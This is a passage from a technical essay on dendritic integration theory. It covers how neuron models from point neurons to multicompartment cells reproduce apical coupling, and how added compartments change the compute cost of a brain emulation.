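| About 40 percent of somatic events fade before the far tuft | Layer 5, visual cortex | A second part for the cell body |
| Coinciding events vary in relative size | Layer 5, retrosplenial cortex | The same two parts, with separate inputs |
| The first action potential arrives weakly in far dendrites | Layer 2/3, touch cortex | Two parts, and channels that respond to recent firing |
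| Some events cover only about 11 µm | Layer 5, visual cortex | Many small parts, or a rule for clustered synapses |

Modeling the neuron as two electrically separate parts, the cell body with its basal dendrites and the apical dendrite, accounts for most of what experimenters have seen in awake mice. The clearest separation is between the cell body and the apical trunk. Francioni and colleagues found in 2019 that the sizes of matching events had a correlation of 0.74 between cell body and trunk, compared with 0.92 between trunk and tuft. A model with only one part would be inadequate because the tuft misses many events in the cell body and can respond more or less strongly than the cell body at the same moment.

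The argument for modelling more than two voltages per cell depends on the small local events. These events would need their own voltages only if their effects on firing or learning depended on details that a simpler rule about neighbouring synapses couldn't capture, and the awake recordings don't show whether they do. Two is therefore a minimum for a mouse cell, and the greater isolation of human dendrites gives some reason to expect that a human cell needs at least as many.

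## The simplest neuron model that reproduces apical coupling

The mouse recordings require a model neuron with at least two parts, but they don't show that the parts must be compartments. A hypothetical example with four spike counts is enough to show what a model must include.

Let $b$ be the strength of the basal input that a cell receives over a few tens of milliseconds, and $a$ the strength of its apical input. Suppose the cell responds like this:

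| Basal input $b$ | Apical input $a$ | Action potentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows follow the 1999 experiment. In the fourth, doubling the basal input has less effect than adding apical input. This also fits the experiment, in which some cells burst when the two inputs coincided but never when the experimenters stimulated only the cell body.

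A point neuron sums everything it receives. If apical input has a weight $w$ relative to basal input, the output is $F(b + wa)$, where $F$ never falls as its input grows. To match the table, $F$ has to satisfy

$$F(1) = 1, \qquad F(w) = 0, \qquad F(1 + w) = 3, \qquad F(2) = 2$$

Since $F(1+w)$ is larger than $F(2)$ and $F$ never decreases, $1 + w$ must be larger than 2, so $w$ must be larger than 1. But then $F(w)$ is at least $F(1)$, which is 1, whereas the second row requires $F(w)$ to be 0, so no choice of $w$ and $F$ works. Apical input would have to be stronger than basal input to explain the burst, but weaker to explain why the cell stays silent when apical input arrives alone.

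The contradiction depends on the fourth row. Without it, $w = 0.5$ fits the other three rows if $F$ jumps from 1 to 3 at some input between 1 and 1.5. A point neuron can therefore pass a test that checks only for one, zero and three action potentials. To rule out a point neuron, the test also has to check that extra basal input doesn't produce the same burst.

The proof treats each input as a single total and ignores timing. It doesn't cover a point neuron whose slow channels make its response depend on its recent activity, or one that fires less when it receives more input.

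### One more unit, or one formula

The model now has a second point neuron, H, which receives both inputs and fires when $b + 3a$ reaches 4. When H fires, it adds 2 to the input of the output cell, which otherwise receives only $b$. The number of action potentials the output cell fires equals its total input.

| $b$ | $a$ | $b + 3a$ | Does H fire? | Output | Output with H silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
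| 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | No | 2 | 2 |

All four counts are now right. Silencing H leaves the response to basal input unchanged and removes the effect of apical input, as decoupling does. Scaling H's contribution by a number between 0 and 1 would give intermediate degrees of coupling.

H does less well outside the table. With $a = 2$ and no basal input, the cell still fires twice, which is similar to the 1999 finding that a strong current into the dendrite alone could trigger a burst. But H also fires when $b = 4$ and there is no apical input, so a strong sensory signal would amplify itself. A modeller can fix this by having H receive the output cell's action potential instead of the basal input. An action potential is about the same size whatever caused it, so basal input could then add no more than 1 to H's total.

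The builders of an emulation would also have to know which synapses to connect to H, so they would need to know where on the cell each synapse sits. A wiring diagram that records only how many synapses join each pair of cells doesn't contain that information.

Islah, Etter and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity*, manage without an extra unit. In their artificial network, a neuron's firing rate $h$ is

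$$h = \sigma(b)\,\big(1 + \sigma(a)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If apical input has a weight of 2, the formula becomes $b(1 + 2a)$, which also gives all four counts. It has no dendritic voltage and nothing that corresponds to a calcium spike. Unlike $F(b + wa)$, though, it keeps the two totals separate until one of them multiplies the other.

The network had to identify handwritten characters, some of them blends of two, with the help of a context signal. Matching context raised its accuracy on blended digits from 46 to 98.5 percent. A version with only basal inputs did about as well in four of the five test conditions and was on average 1.9 percent worse in the fifth, where the context contradicted a clear image. When the context was uncertain, multiplying the two signals worked better than adding them if the context was wrong, but worse if it was right.

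So trained point units can make up for most of what they lack, at least in this task. But it is an easy test of the neuron, because a separate trained network had already combined the context with the basal response before sending the apical signal.

### Two compartments and three regimes

*Two-compartment neuronal spiking model...* (Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2024) describes about the simplest model in which the dendrite has its own voltage. The cell body is an adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron that becomes harder to fire the more it has fired. The apical compartment has a calcium current that starts a calcium spike and a potassium current that ends it. A conductance $g_C$ joins the two compartments, and each action potential sends a brief pulse up to the dendrite. Apart from its synapses, the cell's state is seven numbers: two voltages, an adaptation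 current, the calcium concentration, and three variables for how far the channels are open.

The team found the settings with an evolutionary search through at most about 10,000 candidates. The search scored candidates partly against the 1999 experiment and rejected any in which current into the cell body alone opened the calcium channels. This requirement serves the same purpose as the fourth row in the invented example.

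In the winning model, a 950 pA pulse to the dendrite alone triggered no action potentials, and a 550 pA pulse to the cell body alone triggered one. When the dendritic pulse came 5 ms after the pulse to the cell body, the cell fired three. Without a pulse to the cell body, the dendritic pulse had to be at least 1,350 pA to trigger a burst.

The model reproduces the pattern but matches the sizes only roughly. After an action potential, it needed no more than 70 percent of the usual dendritic current, compared with an average of 49 percent in the rat cells. The model's figure may be lower, since the team reports only that 950 pA was enough. For the same current, the dendritic pulse also changed the voltage at the cell body about two and a half times as much as in the 1999 example cell, so the model's dendrite is less isolated. Pastorelli and colleagues left other delays to later work, so it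 is unknown whether the model matches the preferred interval of 3 to 7 ms.

To imitate different brain states, they changed a few settings that stand in for acetylcholine and noradrenaline. The table gives one example of each regime.

| Regime | Adaptation per action potential | $g_C$ | Resting level, dendrite / cell body | Highest firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apical amplification (awake) | 40 | 1 | −53 / −63 mV | About 80 per second |
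| Apical isolation (deep sleep) | 200 | 0.3 | −58 / −68 mV | About 12 per second |
| Apical drive (REM sleep) | 20 | 1 | −53 / −68 mV | Over 100 per second |

The isolated cell has lost more than its apical input. Its adaptation is five times as strong, so it responds weakly to all input, whereas in anesthetized animals input near the cell body can still make these neurons fire. In another version of the regime, $g_C$ stays at 1. The setting may suit deep sleep as a whole, but it is a poor model of decoupling alone, and lowering only $g_C$ would be closer.

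For steady inputs, the team could replace both compartments with a formula. If $I_s$ is the current into the cell body and $I_d$ the current into the dendrite, the firing rate $\nu$ is close to

$$\nu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when the currents are too weak to fire the cell} \\ a_- I_s + b_- I_d + d_- & \text{when it fires without calcium spikes} \\ a_+ I_s + b_+ I_d + d_+ & \text{when calcium spikes occur} \end{cases}$$

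Two straight lines mark the boundaries, so the formula needs ten fitted numbers. Because it gives an average rate over two seconds, it can't show whether the action potentials came in bursts or what happened when one input arrived 5 ms after the other.

The team also built a larger model with 16 main sites: the cell body, the calcium zone, six places in the tuft and eight on the basal dendrites. The extra sites could produce NMDA spikes but made little difference to coupling. Although the team did not refit the calcium and firing mechanisms, the larger model still produced one, zero and three action potentials in the pulse test.

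### Three compartments and the order of inputs

Two compartments can't represent two dendritic branches with different recent histories. *The Tripod neuron* (Quaresima, Fitz and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses three, a cell body and two separate dendrites, each with its own voltage. The dendrites contain no calcium channels, but their NMDA receptors pass much more current once the local voltage rises above about −40 mV.

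How long a dendrite holds a signal depends roughly on

$$\tau_d \approx \frac{C_d}{g_{ax} + g_m}$$

where $C_d$ is the dendrite's capacitance, $g_m$ is its leak and $g_{ax}$ is its electrical link to the cell body. A longer dendrite has more capacitance and a weaker link, so it loses charge more slowly. After an NMDA spike, it can stay at a raised voltage for a while, which gives the cell a short memory. If one signal arrives on the left branch and another then arrives on the right, the cell's state differs from the state it would reach in the opposite order.

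Quaresima and colleagues found that this was enough to detect transitions and sequences in tasks where a single-compartment model failed. They based the dendrites on measurements from human pyramidal cells and made the cell body reset to a low voltage, so that any burst had to come from the dendrites.

The Tripod is a better model of branches than of apical coupling. It lacks the calcium spike, so it can't reproduce the mechanism that Larkum and colleagues found in 1999. It is more relevant to the small local events that Fişek and colleagues recorded in the tuft, if those turn out to affect what the cell does.

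### A detailed cell, and networks trained to copy it

Detailed work usually starts from a model of a rat layer 5 cell that Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011. The model has several hundred compartments with several kinds of ion channel, and the team fitted the channel densities to recordings. It reproduces both the calcium spike that follows a back-propagating action potential and the cell's ordinary firing in response to steady current. It has no metabotropic receptors, so its coupling doesn't change on its own between waking and sleep.

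Researchers have reduced the apical part of such models to fairly simple functions. In *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, Shai (2015) used a detailed model of a mouse cell and found that the combined effect of tuft input and blocked calcium channels can be described by a composite sigmoid, one S-shaped curve inside another. In *Transfer functions for burst firing probability in a model neocortical pyramidal cell*, Graham, Kay and Phillips (2024) derived functions that give the probability of a burst for given strengths of basal and apical input.

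According to Adeel and Bilal (2026), in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, those functions separate an amplification regime, where basal input mostly determines the chance of a burst, from a drive regime, where apical input does. A burst is most likely when both inputs are strong, a condition they link to imaginative thought while awake. They use simplified versions of the functions in an image-recognition network. The amplification rule is $R + RC$, where $R$ is the evidence and $C$ the context, the same product that Islah and colleagues use. They say these regimes don't imply that the network is conscious. The gate reading doesn't imply it either, because an image classifier that multiplies two signals has no loop with a thalamus for the product to control.

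Copying everything a detailed neuron model does is much harder. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed layer 5 model, millisecond by millisecond, and needed five to eight layers to do it. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from interactions among neighbouring synapses. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed model with fewer than 10,000 parameters by giving their own model internal memories that fade at different rates.

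Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned this kind of copying into a measure of complexity. They trained a fixed network, with three hidden layers of 128 units, to copy detailed models of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells. For each copy they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with an action potential than to a random one without. Their complexity index is

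$$FCI = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\log_{10}\!\big[1000\,(1 - AUC)\big]$$

It is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9. The average was 0.22 for the rat cells and 0.38 for the human cells. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.997 and 0.994, so the error was roughly twice as large for the human cells.

Even with AUCs that high, a copy can make more false predictions than correct ones, because most milliseconds contain no action potential. Suppose a cell fires five times a second and its copy has an AUC of 0.994. If the copy's scores for each millisecond follow bell curves, as in the standard form of signal detection theory, and it wrongly predicts an action potential in 1 percent of the empty milliseconds, it correctly predicts about 89 percent of the real ones. That is four or five correct predictions a second and about ten false ones.

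Total dendritic area alone accounted for 74 percent of the variation in complexity among the cells. Layer 5 cells were more complex than layer 2/3 cells in rats but less complex in humans, so the cells central to DIT aren't necessarily the hardest ones in a human brain to copy.

### Why coupling needs less than a copy

The deep networks show that no very simple model can predict each action potential of a layer 5 cell to the millisecond. Coupling is a much smaller part of the cell's behaviour, so a simple model might still reproduce it.

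A model of coupling has to keep track of two totals and get the order and rough timing of the inputs right, whereas a copy has to respond correctly to any pattern of activity across thousands of synapses, including patterns in which moving one input to a neighbouring branch changes the result. Timing errors also count differently, because a copy that fired a three-spike burst 2 ms late would score three misses and three false alarms on a test with 1 ms precision, even though the thalamus would still receive a burst.

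Nor does a good copying score guarantee coupling. Suppose that one in every 100 of a cell's action potentials is an extra one caused by a calcium spike. A copy that predicts all the others perfectly, but can't tell these from empty milliseconds, has an AUC of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$$

That is slightly better than the average for the human cells, even though the copy has no coupling. The output cell with H has the coupling but would score very poorly on the same test. Anyone building an emulation should therefore test for coupling separately, with inputs that arrive together and apart, in both the waking and the anesthetized state.

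### Turning coupling up and down in a network

On the gate reading, coupling controls activity across the cortex, so changing it in a simulation should change the activity of the whole network. Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*, tested this with thousands of simulated layer 5 cells. They describe each cell as having two compartments, but the apical one is only a switch. If its input over the previous 25 ms is strong enough, the cell body switches from firing single action potentials to bursts.

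The simulations varied the coupling, $\beta$, from 0 to 1, and also how similar the apical inputs to neighbouring cells were. At $\beta = 0$ no cell could burst, and the average firing rate was 2 per second. At $\beta = 1$ every cell fired only in bursts, and the rate reached 30 per second. At both extremes, apical input no longer affects a cell's output, so the network is effectively made of point neurons.

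The team estimated integrated information, $\Phi^*$, from the activity of 100 patches of the network. $\Phi^*$ measures how much better the patches' present can be predicted from their joint past than from each patch's own past. It was highest at about half coupling, when neighbouring cells received similar apical input. The firing rate kept rising with $\beta$, so a higher rate can't explain the peak. A mixture of single action potentials and bursts is also realistic, since *Burst control* reports one in thick-tufted layer 5 cells.

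*A thalamocortical substrate for integrated information via critical synchronous bursting* (2023) describes a related simulation in which input from the thalamus set the coupling. Integrated information again peaked at an intermediate level of coupling. At that level, the amount of synchronous bursting varied over time, and the bursting rate matched rates measured in layer 5.

These results support the idea that coupling can shape large-scale activity, and the middle peak fits the suggestion by Phillips and colleagues that coupling can be too strong for consciousness as well as too weak. The results are weaker evidence that coupling shapes activity this way in real brains. Munn and colleagues matched their settings to recordings from two macaques falling asleep and waking, and from people who were awake, dreaming or anesthetized. This identifies the settings that best reproduce each state,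 but other changes in a brain could produce similar recordings. $\Phi^*$ is also a statistic of the simulated activity, so a high value doesn't indicate how much causal power the computer has, which is what matters in integrated information theory.

### Perceptual switches in a loop of 190 cells

The simulation by Whyte and colleagues, which reproduced the results from the whisker experiments, is smaller and more detailed. It has 90 layer 5 cells, 90 inhibitory cells and 10 thalamic cells. Each layer 5 cell has separate voltages for its body and apical dendrite.

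The apical equation shows why coincidence matters. Below about 539 pA of input, the dendrite always returns to rest. Above about 647 pA, it always goes into a calcium spike. Between those values, both rest and the calcium spike are stable states, so a back-propagating action potential can determine which one the dendrite ends up in. When the apical voltage passes −30 mV, the cell body can switch to bursting. The model produces bursting by resetting the cell body's voltage to −55 mV instead of −65 mV after each action potential and reducing its adaptation.

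No current flows between the cell body and the dendrite. The cell body sends the dendrite a fixed pulse, and the dendrite changes the rule by which the cell body resets. The dendrite is therefore not a compartment in the sense of a piece joined to others by an electrical conductance, although Whyte and colleagues call it one. It works much more like H. So a model that two of DIT's originators helped build treats coupling as an exchange of signals.

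In the rivalry simulations, two groups of cells, each representing one of two competing pictures, took turns suppressing each other. When the pictures were equally strong, each turn lasted about three seconds on average. Weakening one picture lengthened the stronger picture's turns to about 6.5 seconds but shortened the weaker picture's turns only to about 2 seconds. Strengthening both pictures made the switches more frequent. People experiencing rivalry show both effects.

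In the model, exciting the apical dendrites of one group lengthened its turns, and inhibiting them shortened its turns. These predictions required modelling the dendrites, because a plain point neuron has no separate apical part to excite or inhibit.

But rivalry itself didn't require dendrites. Earlier simulations had produced it with point neurons, and Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that a model tracking only each group's average firing rate would describe the large-scale behaviour well, so thalamic control of bursting is "not strictly speaking necessary" for that. They included it to explain what the cells do and how drugs or light would alter the switches. They also used only firing rates to decide which picture was perceived. A picture counted as perceived when the cells representing it averaged 5 more action potentials per second than the other group for longer than 250 ms.

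### A separate variable for slow control

H can be on or off, but something has to decide which. In DIT, this is the job of the metabotropic receptors and the thalamus. Pastorelli and colleagues set the coupling from outside, as one might set a dial before each run. Whyte and colleagues instead give each layer 5 cell a coupling variable $g$, which thalamic action potentials push towards 1. Without them it decays:

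$$g(t) = g(0)\, e^{-t/800\ \text{ms}}$$

The value of $g$ is both the probability that an action potential reaches the dendrite and the probability that a calcium spike switches the cell body to bursting. The 800 ms comes from an estimate of how long the effects of metabotropic glutamate receptors last.

The cell's fast variables could not replace $g$, because they would lose almost all trace of thalamic activity within a fraction of a second. After 800 ms without thalamic input, $g$ is still at 37 percent of its starting value, while a signal through the model's NMDA receptors, which decays with a time constant of 100 ms, has fallen to 0.03 percent.

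For some purposes, the coupling can stay fixed. When Whyte and colleagues held it constant, rivalry continued with realistic timing across a wide range of settings, provided the coupling was reliable. A fixed value might therefore be enough to simulate an animal that stays awake. A brain emulation has to fall asleep, wake up and respond to anesthetics through its own simulated thalamus and brainstem, so it needs a value that its activity can change.

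A single coupling value for the whole brain probably isn't enough either. During rivalry, typical coupling was about 0.98 in the dominant group and 0.1 in the suppressed one, and the groups switched roles every few seconds. If real coupling varies that much between neighbouring populations, an emulation needs a local coupling variable, though perhaps not one for every cell. In the simulation, each thalamic cell projects to the same nine layer 5 cells, so those nine could share a single value of $g$. Real thalamic fibres overlap, which would make sharing less exact, and nobody has measured how finely the thalamus can adjust coupling in an awake cortex.

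### Which model each reading of DIT requires

On the gate reading, a model has to sum apical and basal inputs separately, produce a burst when the two coincide, and let slow signals strengthen or weaken that effect. One added unit and one slow variable can do this without compartments. A model of average firing rates only is riskier, because the thalamus may respond to bursts as well as to the number of action potentials.

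On the constituent reading, the model must include something that corresponds to the dendritic event, so the number of compartments it needs depends on what that event is. Two compartments can produce a calcium spike. If the NMDA spikes on individual thin branches are also part of experience, the model needs many more compartments.

| Model | Gate reading | Constituent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Islah and colleagues: one formula, no dendritic voltage | Enough only if burst timing doesn't matter | Not enough |
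| Output cell with H and a slow variable | Enough in principle | Not enough |
| Whyte and colleagues: two voltages, no current between them | Enough in principle | Unclear |
| Pastorelli and colleagues: two joined compartments | Enough once the thalamus can set the coupling | Enough if the event is a calcium spike |
| Hay's detailed cell | More than enough, with slow control added | Enough even if NMDA spikes count |
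| Deep network copying a detailed cell | Enough if it learned both coupled and decoupled behaviour | Not enough |

The unclear case, Whyte and colleagues' model, is awkward for the constituent reading. The model's dendrite has its own voltage and calcium spike, and its activity combines with the cell body's signal at the right moment. The model lacks only a term for current flowing between the dendrite and the cell body. A defender of the reading who says the model doesn't qualify has to explain why that term matters to experience, and one who says it does qualify has to explain why H, which also responds when the two inputs coincide, doesn't.

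## What added compartments do to the cost of an emulation

Giving each cortical cell hundreds of compartments can increase an emulation's arithmetic by a factor of thousands, but the increase depends heavily on how the software handles synapses.

### The formula and its inputs

Simulation software does two main kinds of arithmetic. When an action potential reaches a synapse, the software works out its effect on the receiving cell. At every time step, it also updates every compartment of every neuron. The number of operations per second needed to keep up with a living brain is therefore roughly

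$$R = S\,f\,c_s + N\,K\,c_k$$

$S$ is the number of synapses, $f$ the average firing rate and $c_s$ the number of operations per synaptic event. $N$ is the number of neurons, $K$ the number of compartments per neuron, and $c_k$ the number of operations per compartment per second. If some neurons have more compartments than others, the second term is a sum over groups of neurons with the same number of compartments.

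An estimate for the human cortex can start from the 16 billion neurons that *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assigns to it in a whole-brain simulation. The number of synapses is less certain. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with $10^{14}$ synapses as matching the cortex to within an order of magnitude, but also treats $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ connections as about a tenth of the cortex's total, which implies about $3.5 \times 10^{14}$. The calculation below uses $1.5 \times 10^{14}$.

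Estimates of the computation each compartment needs usually rely on counts that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reproduced them in their 2008 Future of Humanity Institute roadmap for whole brain emulation. Simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron for one millisecond takes 5 operations, while a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which has explicit sodium and potassium channels, takes 1,200. These counts cover only the cell body, but Sandberg and Bostrom assume that each added compartment needs about as many operations. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give ranges of 4 to 40 operations for the integrate-and-fire model and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

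The remaining inputs are assumptions: one action potential per second, 10 operations per synaptic event, and a 5 percent share for thick-tufted layer 5 cells, the class with the most reliable calcium spikes.

### Four cases

The table gives the required computation in units of $10^{15}$ operations per second. Cells without added compartments remain integrate-and-fire neurons, and each compartment in the other cells requires the full computation of a Hodgkin–Huxley model.

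| Emulation of the cortex | Synapses | Neurons | Total | Relative to point neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons throughout | 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Two compartments in thick-tufted layer 5 cells only | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 200 compartments in those cells only | 1.5 | 192 | 194 | 120 |
| 200 compartments in every cortical cell | 1.5 | 3,840 | 3,842 | 2,400 |

In the first case, synapses account for 95 percent of the computation, so the neurons could require several times more without changing the total much. But a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes as much computation as 240 integrate-and-fire neurons, so even a small share of detailed cells soon dominates the total.

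Most of the increase in the second case comes from equations that require more computation. The two-compartment model by Pastorelli and colleagues reduces this by using an adaptive integrate-and-fire cell body, which takes about 10 operations per millisecond in Izhikevich's list. If its dendrite requires as much computation as a full Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, the total is about 1.6 times the point-neuron case instead of 2.2.

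The extra unit H from the previous section requires far less computation. Adding one integrate-and-fire unit to each thick-tufted cell raises the total by about 0.3 percent, and adding one to every cortical cell raises it by 5 percent. On the gate reading, the added computation is no reason to leave coupling out.

The theories focus on layer 5, but other pyramidal cells have apical dendrites too. Giving every cortical cell two Hodgkin–Huxley compartments would take about 25 times as much computation as using point neurons. The 200 compartments in the last case may be too few to copy a cell's shape faithfully. With 1,000, about the number Stuart and Spruston used for their larger reconstructed cells, that case would take 12,000 times as much computation as point neurons.

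### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how the ratios change with the inputs. Each row compares the three detailed emulations with a point-neuron emulation that has the same inputs.

| Inputs | Two compartments, layer 5 only | 200 compartments, layer 5 only | 200 compartments everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.2 | 120 | 2,400 |
| Thick-tufted cells are 10 percent of the total | 3.4 | 240 | 2,400 |
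| Integrate-and-fire neurons take 40 operations per ms | 1.9 | 91 | 1,800 |
| $10^{14}$ synapses | 2.8 | 180 | 3,600 |
| 10 action potentials per second | 1.1 | 14 | 260 |
| $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ synapses and 10 action potentials per second | 1.05 | 6.5 | 110 |
| Every synapse updated every 0.1 ms | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.3 |

The firing rate is the most important biological input. Golosio and colleagues say that cortical neurons fire up to about ten times a second, so an average of 10 is high and 1 may be low. A higher rate increases the computation needed for point neurons but not for the compartments, so the ratio falls.

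The last row has a much larger effect, which comes from a choice about software. The first six rows assume event-driven synapses, which need no computation until an action potential arrives. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, time-based simulations instead update every neuron and synapse, typically every 0.1 ms. At 10 operations per update, the synapses alone need $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, about four times the number required to give every cortical cell 200 compartments with event-driven synapses.

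The ratio in that row is near 1 because the point-neuron emulation now needs about 10,000 times more compute and the dendrites add little to that total, not because the dendrites themselves need little. Anyone who says that compartments would make an emulation need a thousand times more compute is assuming efficient synapses and a low firing rate.

### Published estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for emulating a human brain ran from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on how much biology the emulation had to include. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that using multicompartment neurons adds three to four orders of magnitude to the computation required, which agrees with the 2,400 above. They predicted that supercomputers would be fast enough to emulate spiking point neurons in 2019, and to emulate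 a brain at the electrophysiological level, with compartments and ion channels, in 2033. The predicted delay for adding dendrites was 14 years, assuming computers kept improving at the same rate.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare only two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other uses neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They judge that running a human brain with either model would need a large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), but no larger than the largest clusters built for AI. With event-driven synapses, the requirement falls by several orders of magnitude, even if the five compartments still update at every step. By the formula above, giving every cortical cell five compartments takes 62 times as much computation as using point neurons if each cell fires once per second, and about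 7 times as much if each fires ten times per second.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about $10^{19}$ operations per second, or 20,000 GPUs. That is more than 6,000 times the point-neuron total in the first table. Most of the gap probably comes from how synapses are handled, since updating every synapse each 0.1 ms gives a total about as large as Schons's. Schons also worked on the 2025 report, so the two estimates aren't independent.

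All these figures count only the arithmetic in the equations, but real machines spend much of their time waiting for data. Each node of LineShine, the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, can do about 120 trillion operations per second. Their simulation of 86 billion point neurons used 18,432 nodes and sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, about 1 percent of those nodes' peak.

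That leaves much of the nodes' arithmetic capacity unused. In principle, the two-compartment case would need about 0.2 percent of the nodes' peak speed to run in real time, and 200 compartments in layer 5 would need about 9 percent. Giving every cortical cell 200 compartments would exceed the peak by about 70 percent. The unused capacity helps only if calculations for the extra compartments aren't also delayed by waiting for data.

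### The same circuit with and without dendrites

A fair comparison keeps the circuit the same and changes only the neurons. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) came close to this by analysing a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex and a version in which other researchers had replaced each neuron with a point neuron that responded similarly. Both versions had the same kind of synapse, in which the current depends on the receiving cell's voltage. The paper also analysed a third model, a large random network of integrate-and-fire neurons with simpler synapses.

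They predicted running times from the equations and the properties of the hardware, and checked the method against real runs. The table shows how many neurons of each kind a single 18-core processor could simulate in real time.

| Model | Neurons per processor in real time |
|---|---|
| Random network, point neurons with simple synapses | 39,000 |
| Cortical circuit, point neurons | 790 |
| Cortical circuit, detailed neurons | 3.9 |

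Dendritic detail made the cortical circuit about 200 times slower to simulate. The two point-neuron models differ in speed by a factor of about 50, so anyone who compared the random network with the detailed circuit would wrongly attribute a 10,000-fold difference to dendrites alone.

On large clusters, the predicted gap between the random network and the detailed circuit shrinks from about 10,000-fold to less than 10-fold. Processors in a large simulation have to exchange action potentials before they can continue, and those running the point-neuron model finish their arithmetic early and then wait. With detailed neurons, processors spend some of that waiting time computing. Schons likewise attributes the slowness of the largest GPU simulation to processors waiting for messages.

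This saving may not last. Feng and colleagues designed their software to use the delay before each action potential takes effect to send it ahead of time, so that most communication happens while the processors are computing. When they increased the machine from 144 to 18,432 nodes and enlarged the model in proportion, the software kept 91 percent of its efficiency. If processors spend so little time waiting for messages, extra arithmetic would lengthen the run again unless they could do it while waiting for memory.

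### What large simulations have achieved

The table lists some of the largest simulations, including two with compartments. The last column is the time the computer needed to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Compartments per neuron | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 6 | Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Mouse-scale network, 2007 | 8 million | 1 | Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 |
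| Random network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 1 | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Human-scale brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 1 | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 1 | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | Several | 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| Human-scale brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 1 | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The K computer's time comes from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). The first two rows, from the 2008 roadmap, are roughly comparable because both simulations ran on the same family of machine. The six-compartment model took over 200 times as long per neuron. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the added compartments, because the faster simulation also had simpler synapses and a low firing rate, and the roadmap attributes most of the slower one's load to synapses.

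The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku is the closest thing yet to a detailed simulation of a whole cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute built it with colleagues in Japan. Dueweke (2025), writing for the institute, reports that it has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) gives the running time as 32 seconds and says that each neuron is a tree of interacting compartments.

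Those compartments may not be able to produce the calcium spikes that the apical dendrite theories require. According to the *Publication* page of the Neulite project, which wrote the simulator, the cells follow the "Perisomatic model". In the Allen Institute's models, this term normally means that the cell body has voltage-dependent channels and the dendrites are passive. A dendrite without calcium channels can't produce a calcium spike, however many compartments it has. If the Fugaku cells follow that convention, the most detailed simulation of a whole cortex lacks apical coupling.

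The run also suggests that the formula underestimates the computation detailed neurons need. Feng and colleagues estimated the run's speed at 7.31 quadrillion operations per second. Over 32 seconds, that is about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. The formula gives 240 million for a cell with 200 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, about a hundredth as much. Both figures are rough, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

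If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the same machine would need about 16 hours to simulate one second of a human cortex at this level of detail. The actual time would probably be longer, because the human cortex has more synapses per neuron than the model. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, as saying that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are "now within reach". He meant that they are technically feasible, and added that making them realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

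Scale is no longer the obstacle to simulating a human brain with point neurons, but these simulations still simplify a great deal. Schons notes that the Fudan model averaged 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain, and that its wiring was inferred from a brain scan. The LineShine model has 100 trillion synapses, but their strengths and delays are set at random and never change.

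JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, is the likely site of a cortex-scale simulation with individual synapses. Futurism reports that researchers at Jülich plan to use it to simulate billions of neurons, and that they have shown a network as large as the human cortex could run there. In the paper by Golosio and colleagues, that size is an extrapolation. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 GPUs of a different machine. For larger networks, they had a few processors build their share of the connections and measured the memory required, without simulating any activity. These tests show that the network should fit in memory, but they don't measure how fast it would run.

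In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) simulated a full-scale point-neuron model of a local cortical circuit faster than real time on one conventional computer node.

### Memory

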